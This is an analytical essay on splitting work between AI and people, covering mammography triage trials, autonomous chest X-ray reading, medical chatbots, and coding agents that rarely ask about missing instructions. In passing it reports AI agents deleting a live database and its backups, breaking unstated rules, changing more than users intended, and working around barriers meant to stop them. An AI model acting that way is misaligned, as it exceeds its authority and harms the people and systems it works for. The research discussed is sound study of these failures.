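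Speed is the most likely reason for the extra minor injuries. Carrier Management (2020) repeated Reveal's finding that Amazon expected workers in traditional warehouses to handle about 100 items an hour, and those in robotic ones as many as 400. Workers who no longer walk between shelves get fewer breaks from reaching and lifting, and repeat the same movements far more often. Robots that work properly can still contribute to these injuries by delivering shelves faster than people can comfortably empty them.

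Amazon could have kept the robots and set a lower target, so dividing the work this way doesn't make the injuries unavoidable. They depend partly on what managers do with the time automation saves. Managers at transfer hubs will face the same choice if driverless trucks arrive all night and an expensive tractor stands idle until someone swaps its trailer. They could add staff and leave time for inspections, or ask the same workers to go faster.

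## Medical imaging: can routine cases be sorted out safely?

Breast screening has better records of failure than freight does, because cancer registries show what later happened to women whose scans looked normal. It is also the best-measured example of dividing work between AI and people by case. Software sorts the scans, and radiologists spend more of their time on the ones it doesn't rate as routine. Three large European studies have tried this, and they differed in how much of the reading people did.

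| | PRAIM (Germany) | MASAI (Sweden) | AITIC (Spain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest radiologists reading a scan in the AI method | Two | One | None |
| How women came to be in each group | Radiologists chose when to use AI | Random assignment | Every woman had both methods |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, with AI and without | 6.7 and 5.7 | 6.4 and 5.0 | 7.3 and 6.3 |
| Women recalled per 1,000, with AI and without | 37 and 38 | 21 and 19 | 55 and 48 |

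### Two readers for every scan

A screening programme invites women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, usually about every two years. In most European programmes two radiologists read each scan, which is called double reading. They discuss doubtful cases at a consensus meeting and recall a woman for further tests if they still suspect cancer. Radiologists find no cancer in more than 99% of the women screened, so they spend a lot of time confirming that scans are normal.

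A radiologist who misses a cancer doesn't find out right away, because women with clear results don't get biopsies. Doctors may diagnose the cancer later, between screening rounds or within two years of the last one, in which case it is called an *interval cancer*. Interval cancers are the most important outcome for judging a new way of reading scans, because a programme can raise its detection rate by finding tiny growths that would never have harmed anyone, and finding those doesn't reduce interval cancers.

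Many interval cancers would occur even if radiologists read every scan very carefully. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists look again at the earlier scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in 31% of the scans and nothing suspicious in the other 69%.

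### MASAI: one reader or two

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the Swedish trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with an AI system called Transpara. The software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software could also mark suspicious spots on scans that scored 8 or higher, but radiologists were supposed to turn on the marks only after looking at the scan themselves. When the software failed to process a scan, two radiologists read it as usual.

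Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group than in the other group. They found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, with almost the same number of false alarms (772 and 765). They also often overruled the software. They were told to recall women with the riskiest 1% or so of scans unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled 38.9% of these women.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, later reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group (82 women) and 1.76 in the other group (93 women). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more interval cancers with AI, given the work it saved. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, which was within that limit. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening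 results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* described the result as a 12% reduction, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. The trial is good evidence that this method isn't much worse than double reading, but only weak evidence that it prevents interval cancers.

Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening caught, was clearly higher with AI:

*sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)*

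That gives 80.5% (338 ÷ 420) with AI and 73.8% (262 ÷ 355) without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

The gain in sensitivity is hard to interpret because radiologists found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Apart from chance, the other 65 must be cancers that would have shown up at a later screening or never. Many of the extra cancers were probably worth finding, since most were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, and the AI group had no increase in the lowest-grade growths inside the milk ducts. If AI mainly found cancers earlier, the AI group should have fewer at the next screening round.

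MASAI also gave radiologists in the AI group risk scores and marks on the images, while reducing the number of colleagues reading the same scans. Dropping the second reader could have caused some cancers to be missed, while the marks helped radiologists find a larger number of others. Despite finding more cancers overall, the AI group found fewer cases of one common type, invasive lobular cancer, with 31 compared with 40 in the other group. That difference may be chance, but a good average can hide a kind of case that the software handles badly.

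The radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez pointed out in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that the trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced readers. Other programmes can't assume they would get the same result.

### PRAIM: a normal label and a safety net

The German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), analysed the scans of 461,818 women. It used software from the company Vara, whose staff were among the authors. The software labelled 57% of the scans normal, but two radiologists still read every scan. If a radiologist passed a scan that the software rated highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert showed where to look again, and the radiologist could accept or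 reject it.

In the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They also found 20 cancers among the 154,891 scans that the software had labelled normal.

A programme could keep the alerts and still have people read the scans labelled normal, and it would then find all 224 cancers. If nobody read those scans, it would miss the 20 cancers, or about one for every 7,700 scans, but radiologists would do roughly 310,000 fewer readings and recall about 1,900 fewer women who didn't have cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that the detection rate would still be 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with 17.6% higher when people read everything.

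Twenty is also a minimum, since it counts only the cancers that radiologists noticed. They spent a median of 16 seconds on scans labelled normal and 30 seconds on those with no label. In the control group, radiologists worked without the AI viewer and found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the software had rated normal. At that rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 such cancers instead of 20. The gap might be due to chance or a difference between the groups, but radiologists may also have looked less carefully when they saw the "normal" label. Two to three years of follow-up should show how many cancers both the radiologists and the software missed, and how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct.

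The comparison between the groups has an unintended weakness. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI viewer, and their worklist already showed which scans had the normal label. Some read the labelled scans in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first couldn't zoom in on all four images together. In effect, they split the work by case themselves, which gave the AI group more of the easy scans.

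Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this "reading behavior bias" by giving most weight to scans that could plausibly have been in either group. Without the correction, the detection rate was about 8% higher in the AI group, so more than half of the reported 17.6% advantage depends on the correction. The method held up when the researchers checked it in several ways, but random assignment would have avoided the problem.

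### AITIC: scans that nobody reads

The Spanish trial tested the arrangement that PRAIM had only simulated. It also comes closest to case allocation, in which Rajpurkar and Topol would let AI handle some cases alone. In *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), 31,301 women had their scans assessed in two ways. One was ordinary double reading. In the other, scans that the software rated low-risk counted as normal without anyone reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

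Radiologists would read only scans scoring above 7, according to *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening programs in Cordoba*, Veeva's summary of the trial's registration. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the trial used the same version of Transpara as MASAI. Scans scoring 7 or less, which one radiologist read in Sweden, were therefore read by none under the Spanish AI method. Among the first 80,000 women in MASAI, radiologists found six cancers in 30,464 such scans, or about one in 5,000.

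The AI method cut radiologists' reading by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But it also raised recalls by 14.8% and failed the trial's non-inferiority test for recalls, because the researchers couldn't show that the increase was within the limit they had set. In absolute terms, radiologists would recall about 220 more women and find about 30 more cancers.

A scan that nobody reads can't lead to a recall or a diagnosis, so the increases in recalls and detection must have come from the scans that people read with AI support. A programme could separate the two parts of the method, either by leaving low-risk scans unread and giving radiologists less help with the rest, or by giving them the help and still having them read every scan. Detection and recalls both rose with ordinary mammograms but stayed about the same with tomosynthesis, which produces a three-dimensional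 image of the breast.

The best measure of the harm from unread scans would be the number of cancers in them. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), by ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the AI tool Transpara, reports 11 cancers missed with AI and 54 without it. The difference is 43, but the detection rates imply only about 30. Perhaps the 11 are just the cancers in unread scans, and radiologists using AI missed others. The company also notes that regulators haven't cleared Transpara for use without a human reader.

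AITIC's paired design tests both methods on the same women, which makes the comparison precise. If one method misses a cancer that the other finds, the researchers can count the miss. But if both miss a cancer, it stays hidden until the woman develops symptoms or comes back for another scan. Suppose a method finds 90 of the 100 cancers known at the end of a trial, a sensitivity of 90%. If 40 more appear over the next two years, the method found only 90 of 140, and its sensitivity was 64%.

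Waiting for interval cancers wouldn't fully solve this. When ordinary reading caught a cancer that the AI method had missed, the woman got treatment, so the cancer could never become an interval cancer. The trial therefore can't show how many interval cancers a programme would have if it left these scans unread. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign women to the two methods, as in MASAI, and follow them for at least two years.

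### Where to draw the line

A scan counts as routine if it scores below a threshold that somebody has to choose. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, reviewed 13 studies and recorded how each chose its threshold. Some used the manufacturer's setting or one fixed on other data. In a Swedish simulation, researchers set the threshold to remove about half of the scans, then checked whether that was safe. In a Turkish study, researchers adjusted the threshold on the same scans they used to test the software, which tends to make the results look better than they should.

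*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of Transpara on 117,709 old Norwegian scans. Two radiologists had read each scan at the time and found 737 cancers. The table shows how many of those cancers were in scans that would have gone unread at different thresholds.

| Scores left unread | Approximate share of scans | Cancers lost, older version | Cancers lost, newer version |
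|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 28% | 5 | 1 |
| 1 to 5 | 49% | 17 | 4 |
| 1 to 7 | 68% | 32 | 10 |

With the older version, which MASAI and AITIC used, raising the limit from 3 to 7 would more than double the number of unread scans but miss over six times as many cancers. A programme could choose either limit, depending on how short of radiologists it is.

For both versions, 99.9% of scans scoring 7 or less had no cancer found at screening or in the following two years. That percentage is high partly because cancer is rare in any group of scans. With the older version, this low-risk group contained 61 of the 200 interval cancers. Both radiologists had missed those 61 too, so leaving the scans unread wouldn't have caused any of those misses. When people and software miss the same cancers, as they did here, a human check of the low-risk scans adds less than one might hope.

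The update didn't help with interval cancers, 67 of which scored 7 or less with the newer version. It also lowered the scores of some cancers that the older version had given the top score. Installing an update therefore changes which scans count as routine, so the hospital should check the threshold again. Moving the software to another country could matter even more. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) found in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* that its accuracy varied so much between studies that a new programme has to test the software on its own scans rather than rely on the average.

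### Chest X-rays

Chest X-rays are harder to sort because they can show dozens of different problems. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of software that picks out normal X-rays without a radiologist. The share the software cleared ranged from 15% to 99.8%.

The 99.8% came from a study of about a million X-rays in India. Almost all of the scans the software cleared were normal, but it missed 1,011 of the 3,033 abnormal ones. Abnormal scans were so rare that a program that cleared every X-ray would have been right 99.7% of the time. Judging such a system therefore requires knowing what share of abnormal scans it catches, as well as what share of cleared scans are normal.

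The software was much less accurate for hospital patients than for the general population. In the general population, it caught 99.9% of abnormal scans and raised almost no false alarms. Among hospital patients, it caught 96.2% and wrongly flagged about 30% of normal scans.

Vasilev and colleagues conclude in their review that the technology is ready for clinical practice. The only large study under real-world conditions was their own, of 575,549 X-rays in Russia. They reported just 290 missed abnormal scans and no false alarms. But those figures imply that 45% of the scans were abnormal, while in the review they put the usual share at 1% to 20%. They seem to have counted as abnormal every scan the software didn't clear, which would make false alarms impossible. An independent trial that followed up the cleared patients would be much more convincing.

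### How much time does sorting save?

Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, estimated that reading screening scans takes up 9% of the working time of Norway's breast radiologists. By that estimate, replacing one of the two readers with AI would save only 4.5% of their time. The rest of their work includes examining women who have been recalled and diagnosing patients with symptoms.

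More recalls can quickly use up the time saved. Hovda and colleagues assume that a reading takes one minute and a recall takes an hour, so each extra recall cancels out the time saved on 60 readings. On those figures, the whole saving in Norway would disappear if the recall rate rose from 3.2% to about 4.9%.

As a rough estimate from the same times, AITIC's method would avoid about 1.3 minutes of reading per woman but add about 0.4 minutes of recall work, so around a third of the saving is lost. For ordinary mammograms alone, where recalls rose more, the loss is over 60%. The added work also comes at a later stage, when a woman has to come back and wait for an answer. In MASAI, the 83 extra recalls would take only about a tenth of the time saved on reading.

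### What women think about unread scans

In *How should artificial intelligence be used in breast screening?* (2025), Popic, Marinovich and colleagues asked 40 Australian women to compare four ways of using AI, after showing them videos about AI and the evidence for each option. AI could advise two radiologists, replace one of them, clear low-risk scans so that radiologists read only the others, or read every scan alone. All the women rejected AI working alone. They disagreed most about whether low-risk scans could go unread by a radiologist.

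Those in favour thought people could stay in control by concentrating on the risky scans, where their skill was most useful. Opponents thought control meant a person looking at every mammogram, and evidence that the software was safe did not change their minds. Better trial results may therefore persuade only some women. The discussions took place in 2022, before MASAI had reported any results, and with only 40 volunteers they can't show how common each view is.

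Some of the women suggested that radiologists could check a sample of the scans cleared by AI. This might reassure people and catch technical faults, such as a badly positioned image, but it would be a poor way to find missed cancers. At about one cancer per 5,000 low-risk scans, a radiologist who checked 1,000 of them would usually find none. According to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, Esperanza Elías-Cabot, who led AITIC, and her colleagues recommend other safeguards: automatic checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the AI's performance once it is in use.

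### Would it work outside screening?

Breast screening is unusually well suited to sorting, even compared with other medical work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where software points out something in an image. It considers open-ended diagnosis separately because that requires a clinician to interpret unstructured information and then plan treatment.

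Every screening scan is checked for cancer, and a biopsy can usually settle whether a suspicious finding is cancer. The software gives each scan a score that researchers can compare with what happened to thousands of earlier patients. Most office work has no such test or score. Toub has no agreed risk score for .NET issues, so he can't move a threshold and see how many more faults get through. He also gets less feedback, because a fault leads to a revert only if someone notices it.

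A software team could still borrow MASAI's more cautious idea of varying the number of reviewers instead of removing them. For example, two people might review changes to security code, while one reviews the removal of old code. The team could also record how risky each task looks beforehand and compare those estimates with the faults found later.

The comparison would need many tasks to be informative. The MASAI researchers calculated that they needed 100,000 women to rule out a 20% rise in interval cancers, because fewer than 2 women in 1,000 have one. The .NET team reverted only three of the agent's changes in ten months. If sorting the work differently made such failures 20% more common, the team would expect 3.6 reverts instead of three, a difference it couldn't distinguish from chance.

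## Does the AI get what it needs at the start?

Breast-screening software answers the same question about every scan, so nobody has to explain the job to it. In most work, someone first has to describe what they want, and the AI has only that description and whatever it can find for itself. Experiments in medicine and software show that a lot of the necessary information is lost at this handoff and that AI systems often proceed without it, though the best recent models seem much better at asking for it.

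### Why people leave things out

Some details seem too obvious to mention. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an accident at PocketOS, which ran a system that car-rental businesses relied on. The user wanted an agent to work only in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, but didn't say so in the instruction. The agent reportedly deleted the live database and its backups.

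In other cases, people don't know that a detail matters. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) imagine a patient who tells a chatbot about vomiting and suggests food poisoning. The patient also has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection, so the vomiting could be a sign of a dangerous complication. A patient who doesn't know this has no reason to mention the missed injection.

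People may also ask for the wrong thing, or not have decided what they want. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) describes a patient who requests a thyroid test. When questioned, the patient reports having been tired for several months and sleeping poorly since a change of shift three weeks ago. A clinician needs to know about the tiredness to judge whether the test makes sense.

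### When people describe symptoms to a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this handoff with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering for each scenario.

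Participants imagined they were the patient. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group. People in the control group could use anything they normally would at home, and they mostly used internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
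| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Language models playing the patient and using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People with a chatbot were less likely to name a relevant condition than the control group, whose odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. The groups didn't differ significantly in choosing a course of action, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

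Only part of the loss happened at the start. The models' replies included a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with about 95% when the models were given the whole scenario, a drop of roughly 26 percentage points. People lost at least another 34 points afterwards by leaving a correct suggestion out of their final answer. The models gave an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions people then listed, 39% were correct, so people were only slightly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

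Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the first message left out information the model needed, and in 7 of those the person added more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could usefully answer.

The models made mistakes of their own. In two cases they focused on a minor detail in the message, and in two others they gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the person gave more details. Elsewhere in the study, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Better input would therefore have prevented only some of the failures.

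### Would newer models or trained users do better?

The experiment took place between August and October 2024, so all three models are badly out of date. The participants were laypeople who were not ill, whereas a real patient can feel the symptoms but may be too frightened or unwell to describe them clearly. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests, but are unsure whether people using them will benefit.

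Hua and colleagues tested newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026, using scripted patients. Each model handled four cases that began with a short, vague message. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. When the researchers told the models to ask questions first, none of the 12 conversations began with such advice.

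But models that asked questions first could still miss important ones. In the vomiting case, none of the three models initially asked about long-term illness or medication, and only one did when given the instruction. The test had only four cases, each run once per model, so it can't show how common such omissions are. It also can't replace a repeat of the 2024 experiment, because a script supplies the important facts at set points.

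Users with medical training may do much better. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of 68 students in which those with a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The students may have known which facts to pass on or which answers to trust, and the percentages don't show which mattered more. Either explanation would support giving people the start and end of a job, provided they know the field.

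### Coding tasks with details removed

Software experiments can isolate the first handoff better. Researchers take a task an agent can do, remove some of the instructions, and see whether the agent asks for the missing ones.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 500 real bug reports and feature requests, which a language model had shortened to describe only the general problem. A second model played the user and could supply the missing details. The agents almost never asked for them unless told to. When required to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the performance it had with the full reports, and the weakest model reached 54% of its own.

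In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) let the models choose whether to ask questions. The table shows the share of coding tasks each model solved at least once in three tries.

| Model | Full instructions | Details removed, no questions possible | Details removed, questions possible | Attempts in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 69% | 73% | 12% |
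| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 73% | 72% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 often asked questions and recovered everything it had lost, while the other three models rarely asked and gained little. Even without asking, the models solved most of the tasks, partly because the researchers deliberately included some where an agent could work out the missing detail.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks they could rarely pass by guessing. Each task had three to five gaps or contradictions, and an agent had to resolve all of them to pass. One database task, for example, asked for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". On software tasks, four leading models scored between 67% and 85% with full information, but only 1% to 9% when they had to decide what to ask. The test is severe, since an agent that noticed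 each of four gaps 60% of the time would notice all four on only 13% of tasks.

Scores have risen quickly since then. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 80% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77% across software and database tasks in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranking. The ranking also listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 38%, up from the 24% first reported, so changes in the testing may explain some of the rise. Even so, current models can at least sometimes tell when they need help.

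Whether agents ask in practice also depends on the product around the model. The ranking's test tells every agent that a knowledgeable person is available. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial coding tools with their usual settings and found that they seldom asked. Strong instructions to ask raised the success rate of OpenAI's Codex from 7% to 53%, but raised Anthropic's Claude Code only from 3% to 15%. These tests used models from earlier in 2026.

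### Missing goals and missing rules

The kind of detail that someone leaves out matters as much as the amount. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed one of three things from the instructions: the goal, the context (such as which file to use) or the rules about what an agent may do. They tested 20 combinations of model and agent software on 48 tasks. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the researchers estimated how much answers would have helped. When an agent had asked a question, they replaced its results with those it got with full instructions.

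| Missing from the instructions | Finished the task | Finished it within the rules | Estimated success if someone had answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Rules | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

When agents weren't given the rules, they finished as many tasks as before but broke an unstated rule every time. The study's design partly explains this result, because the researchers scored agents on rules nobody had told them and offered them tools that broke those rules. But missing rules are still a practical problem because the work looks finished, whereas a missing goal usually leads to unfinished work that a reviewer can see. The agent also rarely asks about a missing rule, because nothing seems to be in its way.

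Ji and colleagues found similar behaviour in routine software operations, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release. They varied how clearly 2,208 instructions stated the action, its target and its scope. In 56% to 68% of the runs where agents acted, the agents changed the wrong thing or went further than the user intended. They were allowed to act without asking for approval, which many organisations wouldn't permit on a live system.

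When someone is available to answer questions, a vague goal can be worse than a missing one, because it can give an agent just enough to start on the wrong job. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, agents with no one to ask did better with a vague goal (25.0%) than with none (12.5%). But agents asked more often when the goal was missing, so with someone there to answer, the estimates were 31.6% for a vague goal and 36.6% for a missing one.

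### What questions cost

The AI's questions take up the human attention that this division of work is meant to save. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was either waiting to help or very busy. In 300 attempts at tasks using various software tools, it asked 266 questions of the waiting user and 124 of the busy one. Being able to ask raised its average score for partial progress by 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 with the busy one. The extra 142 questions therefore added 8.9 points, less than half as much per question as the first 124.

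An agent can ask fewer questions if it looks for the answers first. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that the Claude Sonnet models explored the code and then asked roughly four questions, mostly about how the software should behave. Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six, including some it could have answered by reading the code. DeepSeek's model often asked about technical details that the user didn't know.

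Gains will probably be smaller outside these experiments, because the "user" was a language model or program that held the missing answers and replied at once. In the medical study, simulated patients named a relevant condition almost twice as often as real people did, and their results didn't predict which scenarios real people would find hard. A maintainer knows more about the code than most patients know about medicine, but may still be busy, forgetful or wrong.

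### Writing the specification down

Some software teams try to prevent these gaps with *spec-driven development*. A developer and an agent first write down what the software should do, often with a design and a list of tasks. The developer corrects this document before the agent writes any code. The document also preserves decisions that would otherwise be lost in an old chat.

*Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 21 practitioners, Reddit discussions and 266 active, popular projects from a collection of 470,795 specification files. Detailed specifications may help agents, but they go out of date more easily as the code changes. Practitioners mostly described checking the code against the specification when they finished a change, not afterwards. An agent that reads an outdated specification months later could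 follow instructions that contradict the current code.

These findings describe how people work but don't measure how many defects they avoid. Agarwal and colleagues also found that existing evidence on the method came largely from companies selling the tools. The experiments with missing details provide indirect support, because agents did much better with full instructions. But they don't show that writing a specification makes people remember details they would otherwise have left out. The developer who reported the Base64 bug could have written a much longer specification and still not thought of the related faults.

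A fair test would randomly assign similar tasks to a written specification or an ordinary issue, then compare faults, rework and total human time, including the time spent writing the specification or issue.

### Letting AI ask the questions

Another solution is for AI to lead the opening interview, as a doctor does. Doctors ask about symptoms because they don't expect patients to know which ones matter. In a 1975 study that Hua and colleagues cite, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history matched the final one in 66 of 80 cases.

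How doctors ask makes a difference. Sorin and Klang describe a study in which family doctors asked patients whether there was "something else" they wanted to discuss. Fewer concerns went unaddressed than before, and visits didn't get longer. An AI interviewer could ask this every time, even when the clinic is running late.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports the strongest trial of the idea. Researchers at two Chinese medical centres randomly assigned 2,069 patients to see a specialist with or without first talking to PreA, a chatbot that took their history and wrote a report. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used PreA on their own and 4.41 minutes for those who didn't use it. Patients also found it easier to communicate with the doctor, and specialists rated the coordination of care much higher.

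Doctors saved 1.3 minutes per consultation, but patients spent about 3.5 minutes with the chatbot, so their total time rose from 4.4 to about 6.6 minutes. That may be worthwhile if they would otherwise have spent that time waiting. However, doctors in the comparison group received a report with only the patient's age and sex, so almost any history would have been an improvement. As Sorin and Klang point out, shorter consultations don't show that doctors understood the main problem more accurately.

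AMIE, a conversational medical AI from Google, has had a smaller test with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), 100 people completed supervised text conversations with it before a primary care appointment. Its diagnoses and treatment plans were similar in overall quality to those of the patients' doctors, and both patients and clinicians responded well to it. However, the study had no comparison group without AMIE, and every patient had a single complaint that staff had already judged not to be an emergency.

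Two more patients had to leave the study after concerns about pregnancy or mental health emerged. Both wanted to discuss something other than the complaint in their chart. This is encouraging because an interview could correct a mistaken starting point. But excluding such patients means the study provides little evidence about the people for whom the opening interview matters most.

### Does the start still belong to the person?

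An AI interview creates another handoff, because someone has to summarise the conversation for the next person or system. In one study of 100 emergency department notes, 47% of GPT-4's summaries left out clinically relevant information. GPT-4 is an old model and was summarising existing notes, but drawing out the right fact in an interview doesn't help the next person or system if the summary leaves it out.

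Sorin and Klang recommend that patients check the summary. Patients could correct a wrong date or a symptom they never mentioned, but they would be much less likely to notice a missing fact if they didn't know it mattered. The patient with diabetes might read an accurate account of the vomiting and approve it without thinking of the insulin. Sorin and Klang therefore want researchers to ask patients in trials, separately from the AI interview, what they hoped to discuss, then count how often the main concern is missing or wrong after the interview.

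Interviews work best for facts that a person knows but hasn't mentioned. They can also help someone choose between goals, but the experiments on coding tasks can't show how well, because the simulated user already had a complete answer. The person still has to decide which problem matters most and what result would be acceptable. So people and AI share the work at the start, and AI can do much of the questioning.

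Even a good opening interview can't cover everything. Trinh and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 on database tasks in HiL-Bench with and without access to the database. The model found and resolved 61% of the gaps in the tasks by asking questions when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the written task, because most of the gaps became apparent only after the work had begun.

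## Can work be handed back when it stops being routine?

An agent that discovers a gap halfway through a job can guess or hand the work back to a person. Handing it back works only if the agent stops in time and the person is free to take over and still able to do the job. Coding agents now pause to ask fairly often, but they have also worked around barriers that should have stopped them. Drivers taking over from an automated car need longer to understand the situation than to grab the wheel, and there are early signs that people lose skills, or never gain them, when AI does the work.

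### When should the machine stop?

Developers can train a system to defer by letting it either answer each training case or pass it to a person. They penalize wrong answers heavily and deferrals lightly, so a system that learns to keep its total penalty low will defer when it is likely enough to be wrong. Developers can also leave the system as it is and add a rule that hands back every case where its confidence is below a chosen level.

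The best level depends on what interruptions and errors cost:

*hand back when the AI's chance of being wrong > cost of an interruption ÷ cost of an error*

If an interruption takes 10 minutes and an error takes five hours to fix, the AI should hand back any job it has more than a 3.3% chance of getting wrong. Suppose it has 1,000 jobs, with a 1% chance of error on 800 of them, 10% on 150 and 50% on the other 50.

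| Jobs the AI hands back | Needless interruptions | Errors in the jobs it keeps | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 48 | 240 hours |
| The riskiest 50 | 25 | 23 | 123 hours |
| The riskiest 200 | 160 | 8 | 73 hours |
| All 1,000 | 952 | 0 | 167 hours |

Handing back 200 jobs takes the least total time, even though 80% of those interruptions are needless. A person interrupted that often may well conclude that the agent hands back too many jobs and raise the threshold, which would increase the total time. If an error took only one hour to fix, handing back the riskiest 50 would take the least time.

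The table assumes that people get every returned job right. If they don't, their error rate has to be added to the right-hand side of the formula. If they get 10% wrong, the threshold rises from 3.3% to 13.3%, and the AI should keep the 150 medium-risk jobs. People who are out of practice should therefore get fewer handbacks, which leaves them with even less practice.

A threshold also works only if the AI can estimate its own chance of error. If it puts the chance at 1% when the true figure is 50%, it won't hand the job back at any sensible threshold. The agents that broke unstated rules in Huang and colleagues' experiment had this problem, since nothing in the task gave them a reason for doubt.

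### How often coding agents pause

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has figures from 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
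|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
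| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Many of these pauses aren't strictly handbacks. An agent that offers two designs isn't stuck and only needs the person to choose. The interruptions may be more informative, because in nearly a third of them the person supplied context or corrections, and in some of those cases the agent should probably have asked first.

New users of an AI agent, with about 10 sessions behind them, interrupted it in 5% of turns, where a turn runs from the user's message to the agent's next stop. Experienced users interrupted it in about 9%, although they also let it act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Anthropic thinks people move from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary. Experienced users may also give the agent harder work, which would need more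 correction anyway.

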